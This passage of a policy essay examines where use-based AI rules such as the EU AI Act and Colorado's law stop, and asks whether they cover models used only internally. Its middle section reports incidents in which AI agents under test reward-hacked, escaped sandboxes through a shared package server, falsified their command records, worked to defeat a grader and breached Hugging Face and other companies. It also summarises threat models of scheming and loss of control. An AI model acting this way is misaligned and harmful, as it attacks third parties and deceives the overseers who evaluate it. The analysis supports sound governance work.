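# Risks that application-level AI rules cannot reach

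## What do rules on AI applications cover, and where do they stop?

Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI) regulate what people do with it. A bank that uses software to score loan applicants takes on legal duties because of that use, and the company that sold the software takes on others. Such laws are called application-level or use-based rules, and their duties begin when someone puts AI to a particular use or sells it for that use. A model-level rule instead binds the developer of an AI model, the trained core of a system that turns an input into an output, regardless of how anyone later uses the model.

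The choice between the two matters because one model can underlie thousands of products. A developer may train a single language model and license it to a recruiter, a law firm and a games studio. An application-level rule reaches that model only through products whose uses the law names. Some harms arise outside those uses, such as when a training run goes wrong, a thief copies the model, or a user ignores the rules. The fullest example of application-level rules is the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 and, according to European Sources Online, Parliament and Council signed it on 13 June 2024.

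### How the Act sorts uses

The EU's AI Act sorts AI applications into four tiers by risk. *AI Act* (2024), a short guide to the law, puts most applications on the European market in 2021 in the lowest tier, which is unregulated and includes spam filters and video games that use AI. The second tier covers chatbots and deepfakes, whose makers and users must tell people that they are dealing with AI. Most of the Act's text concerns the third tier, high-risk uses. The top tier consists of practices that Article 5 prohibits, such as social scoring and manipulative AI.

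Two more bans start on 2 December 2026 under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They cover systems that produce realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, or child sexual abuse material. A company breaks these bans if it markets a system for either purpose, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design and the company has no reasonable safeguards against it. A user breaks them only by setting out to make such material. A use-based ban can therefore partly govern the design of a general image generator, but only from the moment of sale, and the Omnibus expressly leaves companies free to develop the underlying capability.

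The European Commission's *Article 6*, a page of its online guide to the Act, describes two routes into the high-risk tier. The first, through product safety law, applies where the AI is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product already needs an outside assessment before sale. *High-risk AI systems*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, mentions the EU laws on toys, radio equipment, medical devices and machinery, though the Omnibus has since moved machinery to machinery law. The second route is the list in the EU AI Act's *Annex III*, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and finally justice and elections. The Annex names particular uses in each area, often narrowly. For example, it lists software that rates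 a person's creditworthiness but exempts software that detects financial fraud.

### One hiring tool, from sale to use

Suppose that in January 2028 a software company starts selling a program that reads job applications and gives each candidate a score. The company is the provider because it developed the system and places it on the market under its own name. Placing a system on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. This use falls under point 4(a) of Annex III, which covers systems that analyse and filter job applications and evaluate candidates.

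Article 6 exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that merely converted every application into the same file format could plausibly qualify, though its provider would have to write down its reasoning and register the system. The company's system does not qualify, because it scores each candidate and the exception never covers profiling. EU law defines profiling as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate such things as a person's performance at work. The exact scope of the exception was still unsettled in the spring of 2026. The European Commission was due to publish guidelines with worked examples by 2 February, but in May it was consulting on a draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

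The company must therefore meet all of a provider's duties. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the Act as amended in July 2026, first lists complying with the technical requirements and putting the provider's name on the product or its documentation. Among other things, the provider must train the program on data that meet quality criteria, check those data for bias, manage risks, secure the program against attack, and keep technical documentation from which an authority can judge compliance. It needs a quality management system and a plan for monitoring the product after sale. If it built the program on another company's language model, it must agree in writing with that supplier on what information and technical access the supplier will provide.

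The European Union noted in the Omnibus that, among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can require an outside assessment body. The maker of a hiring tool therefore does its own assessment before the first sale.

Now a supermarket chain buys the program. The chain is the deployer, which Article 3, as quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing, defines as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The chain must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. It must ensure that the data it feeds in are relevant and representative, keep the program's logs for at least six months, and tell candidates it is using the system. If it has reason to think the program presents a risk even when staff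 follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and stop using the program.

A manager might notice after a year that the program marks down nearly everyone with a gap in their employment. The logs record how the program operated, the documentation describes the training data, and the authority can contact whoever is named on the product. There is someone to question at every step, and the product can be corrected or withdrawn.

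The Act also covers an employer who uses a general writing assistant instead of the specialist product to rank candidates. Under Article 25, whoever turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original maker must then help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out that change of use.

### Four conditions

The Act is easy to apply to the hiring case because of certain facts about the supermarket and its supplier. Its high-risk duties depend on four such facts, though the Act does not set them out as a test.

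1. *A listed use.* Scoring job candidates is in Annex III. When the same language model answers a shopper's question about opening hours, nothing in the Annex matches and the high-risk duties fall away, however capable the model is.

2. *An identifiable and law-abiding deployer.* The supermarket has an address and a personnel department, and it reads the instructions because it means to follow them. Article 26 leaves the deployer to supervise, log and report on its own conduct, which a fraudster will not do. Private individuals have no such duties at all when they use AI for purely personal purposes, under an exclusion in Article 2(10) that Osborne Clarke (2026), another law firm, reproduces in its marked-up copy of the Act.

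3. *Entry into a regulated market.* The provider's duties hang on placing the system on the market or putting it into service, that is, supplying it for first use to a deployer or for the provider's own use. A model still in training has reached neither point, and how far the words stretch to a model that its developer runs only in-house is a question for a later section. Free and open-source systems are outside the Act too, unless someone markets them or puts them into service for a high-risk use, or the bans or transparency duties apply.

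4. *A harm traceable to one use.* A rejected candidate can point to one employer, one program and one decision. Logs, incident reports and the duty to suspend a faulty system all presuppose a trail of that kind. They would reveal little about a harm that thousands of lawful users cause together.

The following sections test each risk against these four conditions. A failed condition does not always count against the whole approach, because some failures come from the drafting and a legislature can fix them, for instance by adding uses to a list. Better drafting would not, however, get criminals to report their own crimes.

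### The case for regulating uses

European legislators had a legal reason to start with products and their uses. The Act is a single-market law, and Article 1, in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, lists the functioning of the internal market as its first purpose, ahead of the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. Market law naturally starts at the point of sale, and the Act uses standard product safety tools, from technical files to market surveillance. Legislators also wanted the rules to be proportionate. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) recounts that the Commission wanted obligations to match the risk of each use, so that a system for screening job applicants would face strict duties and a spam filter would not.

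In the United States, the best-known version of the argument comes from the venture capital firm a16z. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) uses historical examples to make the case. He argues that no single law governs how engineers build computers, and that Congress left the internet's basic protocols alone while courts held people liable for what they did online. Similarly, if someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not regulate hammer-making. He adds that rules on model development would entrench large companies, which can assign dozens of lawyers to complicated compliance work when start-ups cannot. He also argues that such rules would not protect consumers directly, since in most cases the law already forbids the fraud, discrimination or abuse, with no exception for AI. He thinks governments should train prosecutors and enforce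 existing laws.

a16z invests in the kind of start-up that this policy would spare, which is a reason to check the argument rather than to dismiss it. Much of it holds up for ordinary consumer harm. The hammer is the weak part. Punishing the attacker works as a policy because hammer attacks are limited in scale and usually leave an attacker to punish. Where a tool could do a great deal of damage before anyone gets to court, as with explosives, governments do regulate the people who make it. Whether AI models belong with hammers or with explosives is the real disagreement, and the analogy assumes the answer.

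Other defenders argue from what a developer can know. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2024), argued that a model's creator can't guarantee harmless use any more than the maker of a web browser or word processor can, and that liability for such tools would mean only big businesses could build them. He wanted rules on applications in healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. A commentary in Fortune (2026) makes the related point that nobody can test a system before release on every task, with every tool and in every setting, and that some of the tools won't exist yet when the system is certified. It proposes supervising consequential activities continuously, as governments already do with driving and medicine. This seems to be the defenders' strongest argument, since the supermarket knows things about its applicants that no model developer could. Still, the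 argument proves only that tests before release are insufficient, not that they are useless.

Use-based law also sometimes remains applicable as technology changes. An article in Tech Policy Press gives the example of HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records. Congress passed it long before hospitals widely used algorithms, but it governs AI tools today because its duties concern patient data rather than any particular technology.

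The last argument is about enforcement. An essay in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, states its conclusion in its title, *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*. AI-Radar, an Italian site, gives the reasoning. Once a developer releases a model, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, so licences and restrictions on publishing models bind only the companies that comply. AI-Radar recommends sorting deployments by risk instead and scaling the duties to match. Free copying does weaken rules on models that are already public, but it also weakens rules on their use, because people who would ignore a licence can be expected to ignore Article 26. The argument has little bearing on the period before release, when the developer still has the only copy.

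### The Carnegie objection

The most direct challenge to application-level rules comes from Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025). In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, they claim that rules on models and rules on uses may both fail, in many circumstances, to address the most distinctive risks of frontier AI (the most capable systems at a given time). They are concerned about systems that operate with unprecedented autonomy, deceive their developers, commit crimes, or enable large cyberattacks and the spread of biological weapons.

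They object to how model-level rules decide which models to cover. Such rules usually apply above a set amount of training compute, but OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024, beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding while almost certainly falling below the threshold that a Californian bill had proposed. They would rather regulate the few companies at the frontier, five to ten in the United States, perhaps identified by what they spend on research. Their reason, which also applies to use-based rules, is that some of the dangerous things a developer does are neither a use of AI nor a property of any model, such as guarding its algorithmic secrets badly or failing to notice an insider who sabotages its safety systems.

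The authors base this claim on the structure of the rules, and they hedge it by conceding wide disagreement about how serious these risks are and when they will arrive. They also argue that rules on uses are often much more onerous than rules on models, citing the EU Act and the American state bills that followed it. However, defenders use the term "use-based regulation" for two different approaches. Perault mostly wants courts to apply existing law after someone has done harm, whereas the EU wants paperwork, logs and oversight in advance. An argument for Perault's approach does not automatically support the EU's more burdensome one.

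### How a law on uses came to include models

The EU Act no longer regulates only applications. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which pressed for this change, and traces it to August 2021. That month, the institute and others told the Commission that its draft did not address general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks and be built into many different products. The Slovenian presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, suggested treating such AI separately that November, and the French presidency developed the idea in 2022. The Council agreed on duties for providers of general-purpose systems in December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release. Parliament added tiered rules for the underlying models in June 2023, and negotiators merged the two positions that December.

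The resulting chapter binds developers whatever their customers do. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, with lighter duties for open-source releases. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must also evaluate and adversarially test them, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Uuk reads this history as a legislature adapting in time. By adding the chapter, the lawmakers behind the most ambitious application-level law so far also conceded that its list of uses was not enough by itself. A gap in that list is therefore a gap in the Act only if the model chapter doesn't cover it either.

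### What applies when

The Omnibus pushed the high-risk duties back. Together with the dates that Uuk gives for the model chapter, the timetable now runs as follows.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original Article 5 bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans on sexual material |
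| 2 August 2027 | Model duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The European Union said it delayed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The rules for Annex III uses, which include hiring tools, were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 and were delayed by sixteen months. Oddly, in October 2026 the Commission can already enforce the chapter on models, which was added as an afterthought, while the duties at the centre of the original design are still more than a year away.

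A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and one lawful sale before then exempts every later copy of the same type and model. If the software company in the example had sold its first licence in November 2027, neither it nor the supermarket would owe any of the high-risk duties until the system was significantly redesigned. Existing systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

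### Colorado's version

Colorado became the first American state with a comprehensive AI law in May 2024. That law also regulated uses, but it never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. It starts on 1 January 2027, though a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, may well delay it in practice. According to LawFuel, a court has stayed enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a motion that xAI need not file until the state finishes writing the detailed rules.

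Colorado's new law requires considerably less than the European model. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that legislators dropped the general duty of care and the annual impact assessments but kept duties of transparency, disclosure and record-keeping. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The law also states the limit of a use-based rule more openly than the European model does. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, developers are liable only for uses that they intended, marketed or agreed to by contract.

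## Can an AI model do harm before it reaches the market?

Colorado's law and the EU's high-risk rules apply to products that somebody sells or uses. Before a frontier model reaches that point, its developer trains it, tests what it can do and often deploys it internally. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had broken into the computers of organisations that had no part in the tests.

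### Three stages before release

An AI model can run real commands on real machines while it is still being trained. Once the model has learned from large amounts of text, its developer gives it tasks, scores the results and adjusts the model towards whatever earned a high score, a method called reinforcement learning. Many of the tasks come with tools such as a browser or a command line, which turn the model into an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions to reach a goal.

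A model in training can earn a high score by doing the wrong thing, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI gave an example in a technical report of August 2026. It had asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without access to the original. The agent found a flaw that let it reach where the original was stored, copied the answer and received full credit, so the training reinforced the break-in.

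Capability testing overlaps with training. The developer deliberately gives the model dangerous tasks to find out what it could do if someone misused it. In a test of hacking ability, the model must actually hack a practice target, and only the isolation of the test environment keeps it from reaching other people's computers.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety group Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, above all to automate AI research. A system doing this work has privileged access to the company's resources, and its faults could carry over into the models it helps build.

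### Why the safeguards are thinner

Before release, models often run with fewer protections than the versions on sale. OpenAI's products come with classifiers (separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests), standing instructions to stay within bounds, and an optional second model that reviews risky actions. There is a good reason to leave out the classifiers in a test of maximum ability, because testers can't see what the model could have done if a request is blocked. OpenAI also let some models in its tests reason for far longer than its products allow.

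Developers build many safeguards for products, so a research prototype that never becomes one may not get them. OpenAI already monitored its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but it focused more on staff who used models for coding than on research runs. Research agents also need to install software, so someone has to give them a way to get it.

OpenAI measured how often its models attacked infrastructure outside their task, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when it restored the instructions and software that surround the models in its products. These are a company's preliminary experiments on its own products, so the exact figure deserves some caution. If it is even roughly right, a rule that applies only from the point of sale misses the period when this behaviour is most likely.

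### Two predictions from 2025

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in January 2025 that AI safety policy should not centre on testing before release. Its paper *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* compares such testing to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Those tests work because the main risk of a car or a toy falls on the buyer, whereas a powerful model can endanger the public before its developer releases it.

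METR named three ways an AI model could do harm before release. A thief could steal the model, employees could secretly misuse it, or an agent could pursue goals that nobody gave it, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. METR pointed out that society requires laboratories to secure dangerous pathogens long before anyone sells a product made from them. It considered tests before release necessary but insufficient, and wanted developers to test earlier, monitor internal use, secure their models and tell the public more about unreleased ones.

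Stix and colleagues described two scenarios a few months later. In the first, a company unknowingly automates its research with a "scheming" system, one that covertly and strategically pursues its own goals. The system gains access and resources through its work until its operators can no longer reliably correct or stop it, an outcome known as loss of control. In the second, AI speeds up AI research so much that one company gains enormous power without outsiders noticing, and democratic institutions break down gradually or abruptly. The researchers had little direct evidence for either scenario and acknowledged how little outsiders know about what companies run internally.

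### What OpenAI was testing in July 2026

Eighteen months after METR's essay, an incident began with a test called ExploitGym. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a piece of software with a known vulnerability. The agent must turn that vulnerability into a working attack and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof.

OpenAI ran the test on two models without its usual classifiers. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it already sold. The other was a research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to the research model and about 5% to Sol.

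Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct route to the internet and, in theory, no contact with other agents. However, the agents could fetch software packages from an internal server called Artifactory. They all used the same server, so it was a shared space and a possible way out of the sandbox.

Many of the tasks also had no legitimate solution. ExploitGym's creators estimated that 30 to 40% of the target programs could not be attacked through the intended flaw, and OpenAI found 198 tasks that no model had solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

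### Two months of warning signs

The trouble had started in training on 8 May, when an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. It tried to break through Artifactory to reach them and failed. Four days later another agent, missing a different file, left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. More notes followed and grew into a message board. On 13 May an agent looked for the same missing file using the leaked access token of a user of Hugging Face, a company whose platform lets developers share AI models and datasets.

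By 26 May, agents had found a way to the internet through Artifactory, and an internal team at OpenAI had noticed both the message board and some of the forbidden access. A month later, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

On 4 July the agents' traffic brought Artifactory down. Responders then discovered the takeover, rebuilt the server and fixed the flaws they had found. Testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the message board meant. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

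### From a message board to Hugging Face

Agents reached the internet again on 8 July through the rebuilt server. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the first message board existed. The model's agents soon set up a new board by using folder names as messages. Within three hours, METR counted 53 agents and 1,188 messages on the main board. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

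Within hours, the agents had worked out the formula behind the flags and could produce the right answer to any task. They did not just submit the answers, because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that a grader would check their records for the intended method. They spent the following days trying to defeat this check, although according to METR, OpenAI did not run one.

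The effort was organised, with one agent handing out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments because the results would help the group, even though the experiments were likely to ruin their own task. Some developed ways to falsify the record of their own commands, and METR found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all of them small trials.

Agents targeted Hugging Face to look for clues about the grader. On 10 July an agent found 14 users' credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them to the board. The next morning it uploaded a dataset built to make Hugging Face's servers reveal their confidential files. That afternoon another agent ran commands on those servers. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrative access to several clusters of machines.

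About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face breach. They ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

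The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the attackers accessed some internal datasets and credentials, but reports no sign that they tampered with the public models on its site. OpenAI nonetheless calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

### Discovery and repair

Hugging Face was the first to notice the breach. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but it did not know whose system it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data.

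OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, over a different incident. Agents in later runs had broken out again, taken control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys. During the cleanup, responders found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

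The company then blocked ExploitGym, locked away the research model and, on 25 July, stopped all training and use of that model. It removed Artifactory from the test environment, put risky code inside stricter virtual machines and added a second, independent layer of network controls. It extended its monitoring of frontier models' written reasoning to training and tests. Staff who receive a serious alert must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

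OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company made the claim after it knew what to look for. In June it had an alert, and the people who responded chose to let the run continue.

### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. It told its testing partner, Irregular, and the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its findings on 30 July. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates the breaches to between April and July and adds that Anthropic temporarily halted training.

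The tests should have run in closed, fictional environments. Anthropic blamed the breaches on a "configuration error" that had opened these environments to the internet (bne IntelliNews, *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*, 2026). The two victims it could reach had not detected anything and might never have found out without the review.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, according to *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026). Three incidents in that many runs is about one in 47,000. That rate is only partly reassuring. Most of the runs presumably had no open route to a real company, so the rate does not show how often a model with such a route would take it.

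### Configuration error or dangerous behaviour?

One interpretation is that people were at fault. Anthropic's staff or partners left a connection open. OpenAI gave thousands of agents a shared server, set them impossible tasks, switched off its safeguards and let a suspicious run continue. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. In Fortune (2026), a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. On this view, the remedy is better engineering, and the hundredfold drop under production settings supports that.

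This reading fits the Anthropic cases better than the OpenAI one. But according to Paganini, the three Anthropic models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research prototype) behaved differently from one another once there was evidence that the targets were real. An open connection alone doesn't explain that difference, although three incidents are too few to separate the effect of the model from that of the task.

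At OpenAI, the agents got out by discovering flaws that the server's maker did not know about. METR also found that they often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack lay outside their task. One called the task impossible and wrote, "peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to join. A handful considered alerting a human, but none tried. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

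OpenAI's review of the training found that the model increasingly probed forbidden infrastructure during one of the research model's training runs, because doing so sometimes earned a reward. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the incident is one of 44 METR has documented in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

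METR's evidence also has limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove confidential details. There was so much text that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read much of it, and they could not rule out that it misled them. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to copy, whereas METR thinks most wanted to learn how the grader worked. Both agree on the more important point, that the agents were trying to cheat on a test and attacked a third party to do it.

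The behavioural reading therefore seems right for OpenAI, though human mistakes helped create the behaviour. Faulty training tasks rewarded break-ins, and a faulty environment then gave the trained model an opportunity to break in. Better containment would reduce the harm but would not remove the model's tendency to attempt break-ins.

The incident also matches only part of what METR and Apollo had predicted. Agents pursued unintended goals before release, as METR had warned. But they did so during a capability test, so the additional early testing that METR wanted carries a risk it did not discuss in its 2025 essay. The scheming system that Stix and colleagues described has not appeared. The agents mostly tried to fool an automated grader, and METR found only rare, weak signs of reasoning about how to escape human notice. The breaches provide no evidence about the scenario of concentrated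 power. One of METR's investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot", which is a personal judgement about what more capable models might do.

### Which conditions were missing

None of these cases involved a use listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, which has no entry for training a model or testing its ability to hack. A legislature could add one, but the entry would have to cover a developer's work on its own model, and the rule would then look much like a model-level one.

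None of this activity involved entering a regulated market either. OpenAI never meant to sell the research model that did most of the damage. It did sell GPT-5.6 Sol, but the copies in the test ran without the product's safeguards and served no customer. Anthropic was likewise testing what Claude could do. The next section covers how far existing statutes apply to such activity.

Application-level rules also depend on an identifiable, law-abiding deployer, and that condition is easier to meet here. OpenAI and Anthropic have known addresses, lawyers and security staff, and both companies stopped their tests and contacted the victims. A law could have required them to isolate tests or report escapes, so this gap is easier to close than one that involves thieves or fraudsters. A later section covers whether prosecutors could charge the companies over the break-ins.

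The breaches were only partly traceable. Investigators eventually connected each one to particular test runs, but they relied on records that the developers kept for their own purposes. Hugging Face could see what the intruder was doing but didn't know whose agents were involved until OpenAI came forward.

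## Does the law cover AI used only inside the company that built it?

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act applied to the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never offered that model to anyone. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) argues in detail that the Act covers AI used only internally, though he too calls the question open. California and New York have passed laws that expressly mention internal use, but those laws depend heavily on companies' own accounts of what they do.

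### Systems and models under the EU Act

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A system is a model plus whatever lets it act, such as an interface, software tools and access to computers. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to a provider that places a system on the market or puts it into service. For general-purpose models, the same clause mentions only placing on the market.

This wording can fairly easily cover systems that never leave the company. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines putting into service to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". If the supermarket in the earlier example had written its own program for scoring applicants, it would have a provider's duties even if it never sold a copy. The definition does not exempt AI companies.

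Pistillo finds further support elsewhere in Article 2. A company that uses a system under its own authority also counts as a deployer, and the Act applies to foreign companies when people use a system's output in the Union. An American developer that runs a research agent in the United States and sends the results to staff in a European office might therefore fall under the Act.

Applying the law to the system achieves little by itself, though, because the heavy duties for systems apply only to regulated products and the uses listed in Annex III. A developer's use of an agent to write code or design experiments falls into neither category. The relevant duties, on testing, security and incident reports, are in the chapter on general-purpose models, so the dispute is over whether a company can place a model on the market without making it available to anyone outside.

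### How an unreleased model could count as marketed

One argument that the law covers internal use relies on a broad reading of making a model available on the market. This means supplying the model for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. Pistillo points out that another EU regulation, from 2023, defines that phrase to include use in a trader's own business. He concedes that this reading strains the natural meaning of "placing on the market" and leaves hardly any difference between that term and "putting into service".

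He also relies on the Commission's guidelines, which list internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. The full example is narrower than his quotation suggests. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, it covers internal processes only if the company needs them to supply outsiders with a product or service, or if they affect the rights of people in the EU.

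Pistillo's better argument rests on recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. Under the recital, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service. A model can't do much for a company until someone gives it tools and permissions, so on this argument the Act covers most models that a developer seriously uses. He adds that the opposite reading would oddly apply the Act to internal systems built on narrow, weaker models but not to the most capable ones.

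However, the same recital, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts a company from the model duties when it uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, which "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". A small firm that runs its own model to sort invoices would therefore be exempt, but the developer of a frontier model probably would not.

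Another exclusion, in Article 3(63), is more useful to a frontier developer. The article's definition of general-purpose models leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A model outside that definition can't be a general-purpose model with systemic risk either, so the word "always" does not cover it. This exclusion also carries more legal weight than the sentences Pistillo relies on, because it is in an article and they are in recitals, which courts use to interpret articles but not to override them.

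It is unclear what "before" release means for a model that its developer never intends to release. Perhaps that period never ends, and a company could do research with the model indefinitely without any obligations under the law. Or perhaps the exclusion assumes an eventual release and doesn't fit such a model. According to Pistillo, the period ends when the company starts using the model internally as part of a working system. That would matter even for models that are later sold, since OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it.

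### The research exemptions

Two more exclusions concern research. Article 2(6) exempts AI built and used solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a provider markets a system or model or puts it into service.

Pistillo interprets Article 2(6) narrowly. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which loses its exemption once the resulting system goes into service. The Act defines neither term, so he borrows from EU chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. There, scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can take place in a full-scale factory. By analogy, a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study it would count as scientific research, but an agent that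 improves the company's training methods would not.

The analogy is weak, as Pistillo acknowledges. The Large Hadron Collider is scientific research despite its enormous scale. EU data protection law treats scientific research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work, which would suit an AI company. A project's purpose is not a much clearer test than its scale, because a general discovery about how models learn may end up in the next product.

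A narrow exemption also burdens people outside frontier companies. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that ordinary researchers, even those working outside the EU, could face the same rules as Meta, Google or Anthropic without the time, budget or expertise to comply. A court might read the exemption more broadly than Pistillo does in order to spare universities, but that reading would also benefit AI companies.

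He sees less conflict with Article 2(8), which he reads as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external. But he leaves open how much of a model's training falls within that period. That is a substantial gap, because OpenAI's agents first misbehaved during training.

### Was OpenAI's research model covered?

Since the breach, lawyers have argued for both answers. In a Lawfare article, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) starts from OpenAI's research model and argues that the Act may apply to models that a company never releases. She argues that companies cannot assume in-house models are out of scope, and thinks the question is especially important where AI systems help to build their successors.

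Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, argued on The Platform Law Blog that internal research models and pre-market testing generally fall outside the Act. Incidents in controlled test environments may therefore not be covered. He also argued that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, largely does not apply to a model that is not part of a regulated service.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the answer depends on what the company is doing with the model. A coding agent that engineers rely on every day is in service in any ordinary sense, so the case for covering it is good. Running a hacking test on a model is testing, which Article 2(8) exempts. OpenAI was testing its research model in July, so Huijts seems to have the better argument in that case. Applying the "own use" clause would also require showing use "in the Union", and Pistillo notes that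 the meaning of those words is unclear.

However, some of the agents in the breach ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold. Providers of models with systemic risk must manage those risks throughout a model's life, including any period of internal use, so OpenAI could not safely treat the whole incident as exempt research. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Act required a report of the breach, though it may not require one for future incidents. They add that OpenAI informed the European AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI. A breach by an unreleased model acting alone would be a harder case. It is easy to imagine one, since nearly all of the agents in July ran on the research model.

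### Does harm to another company change the answer?

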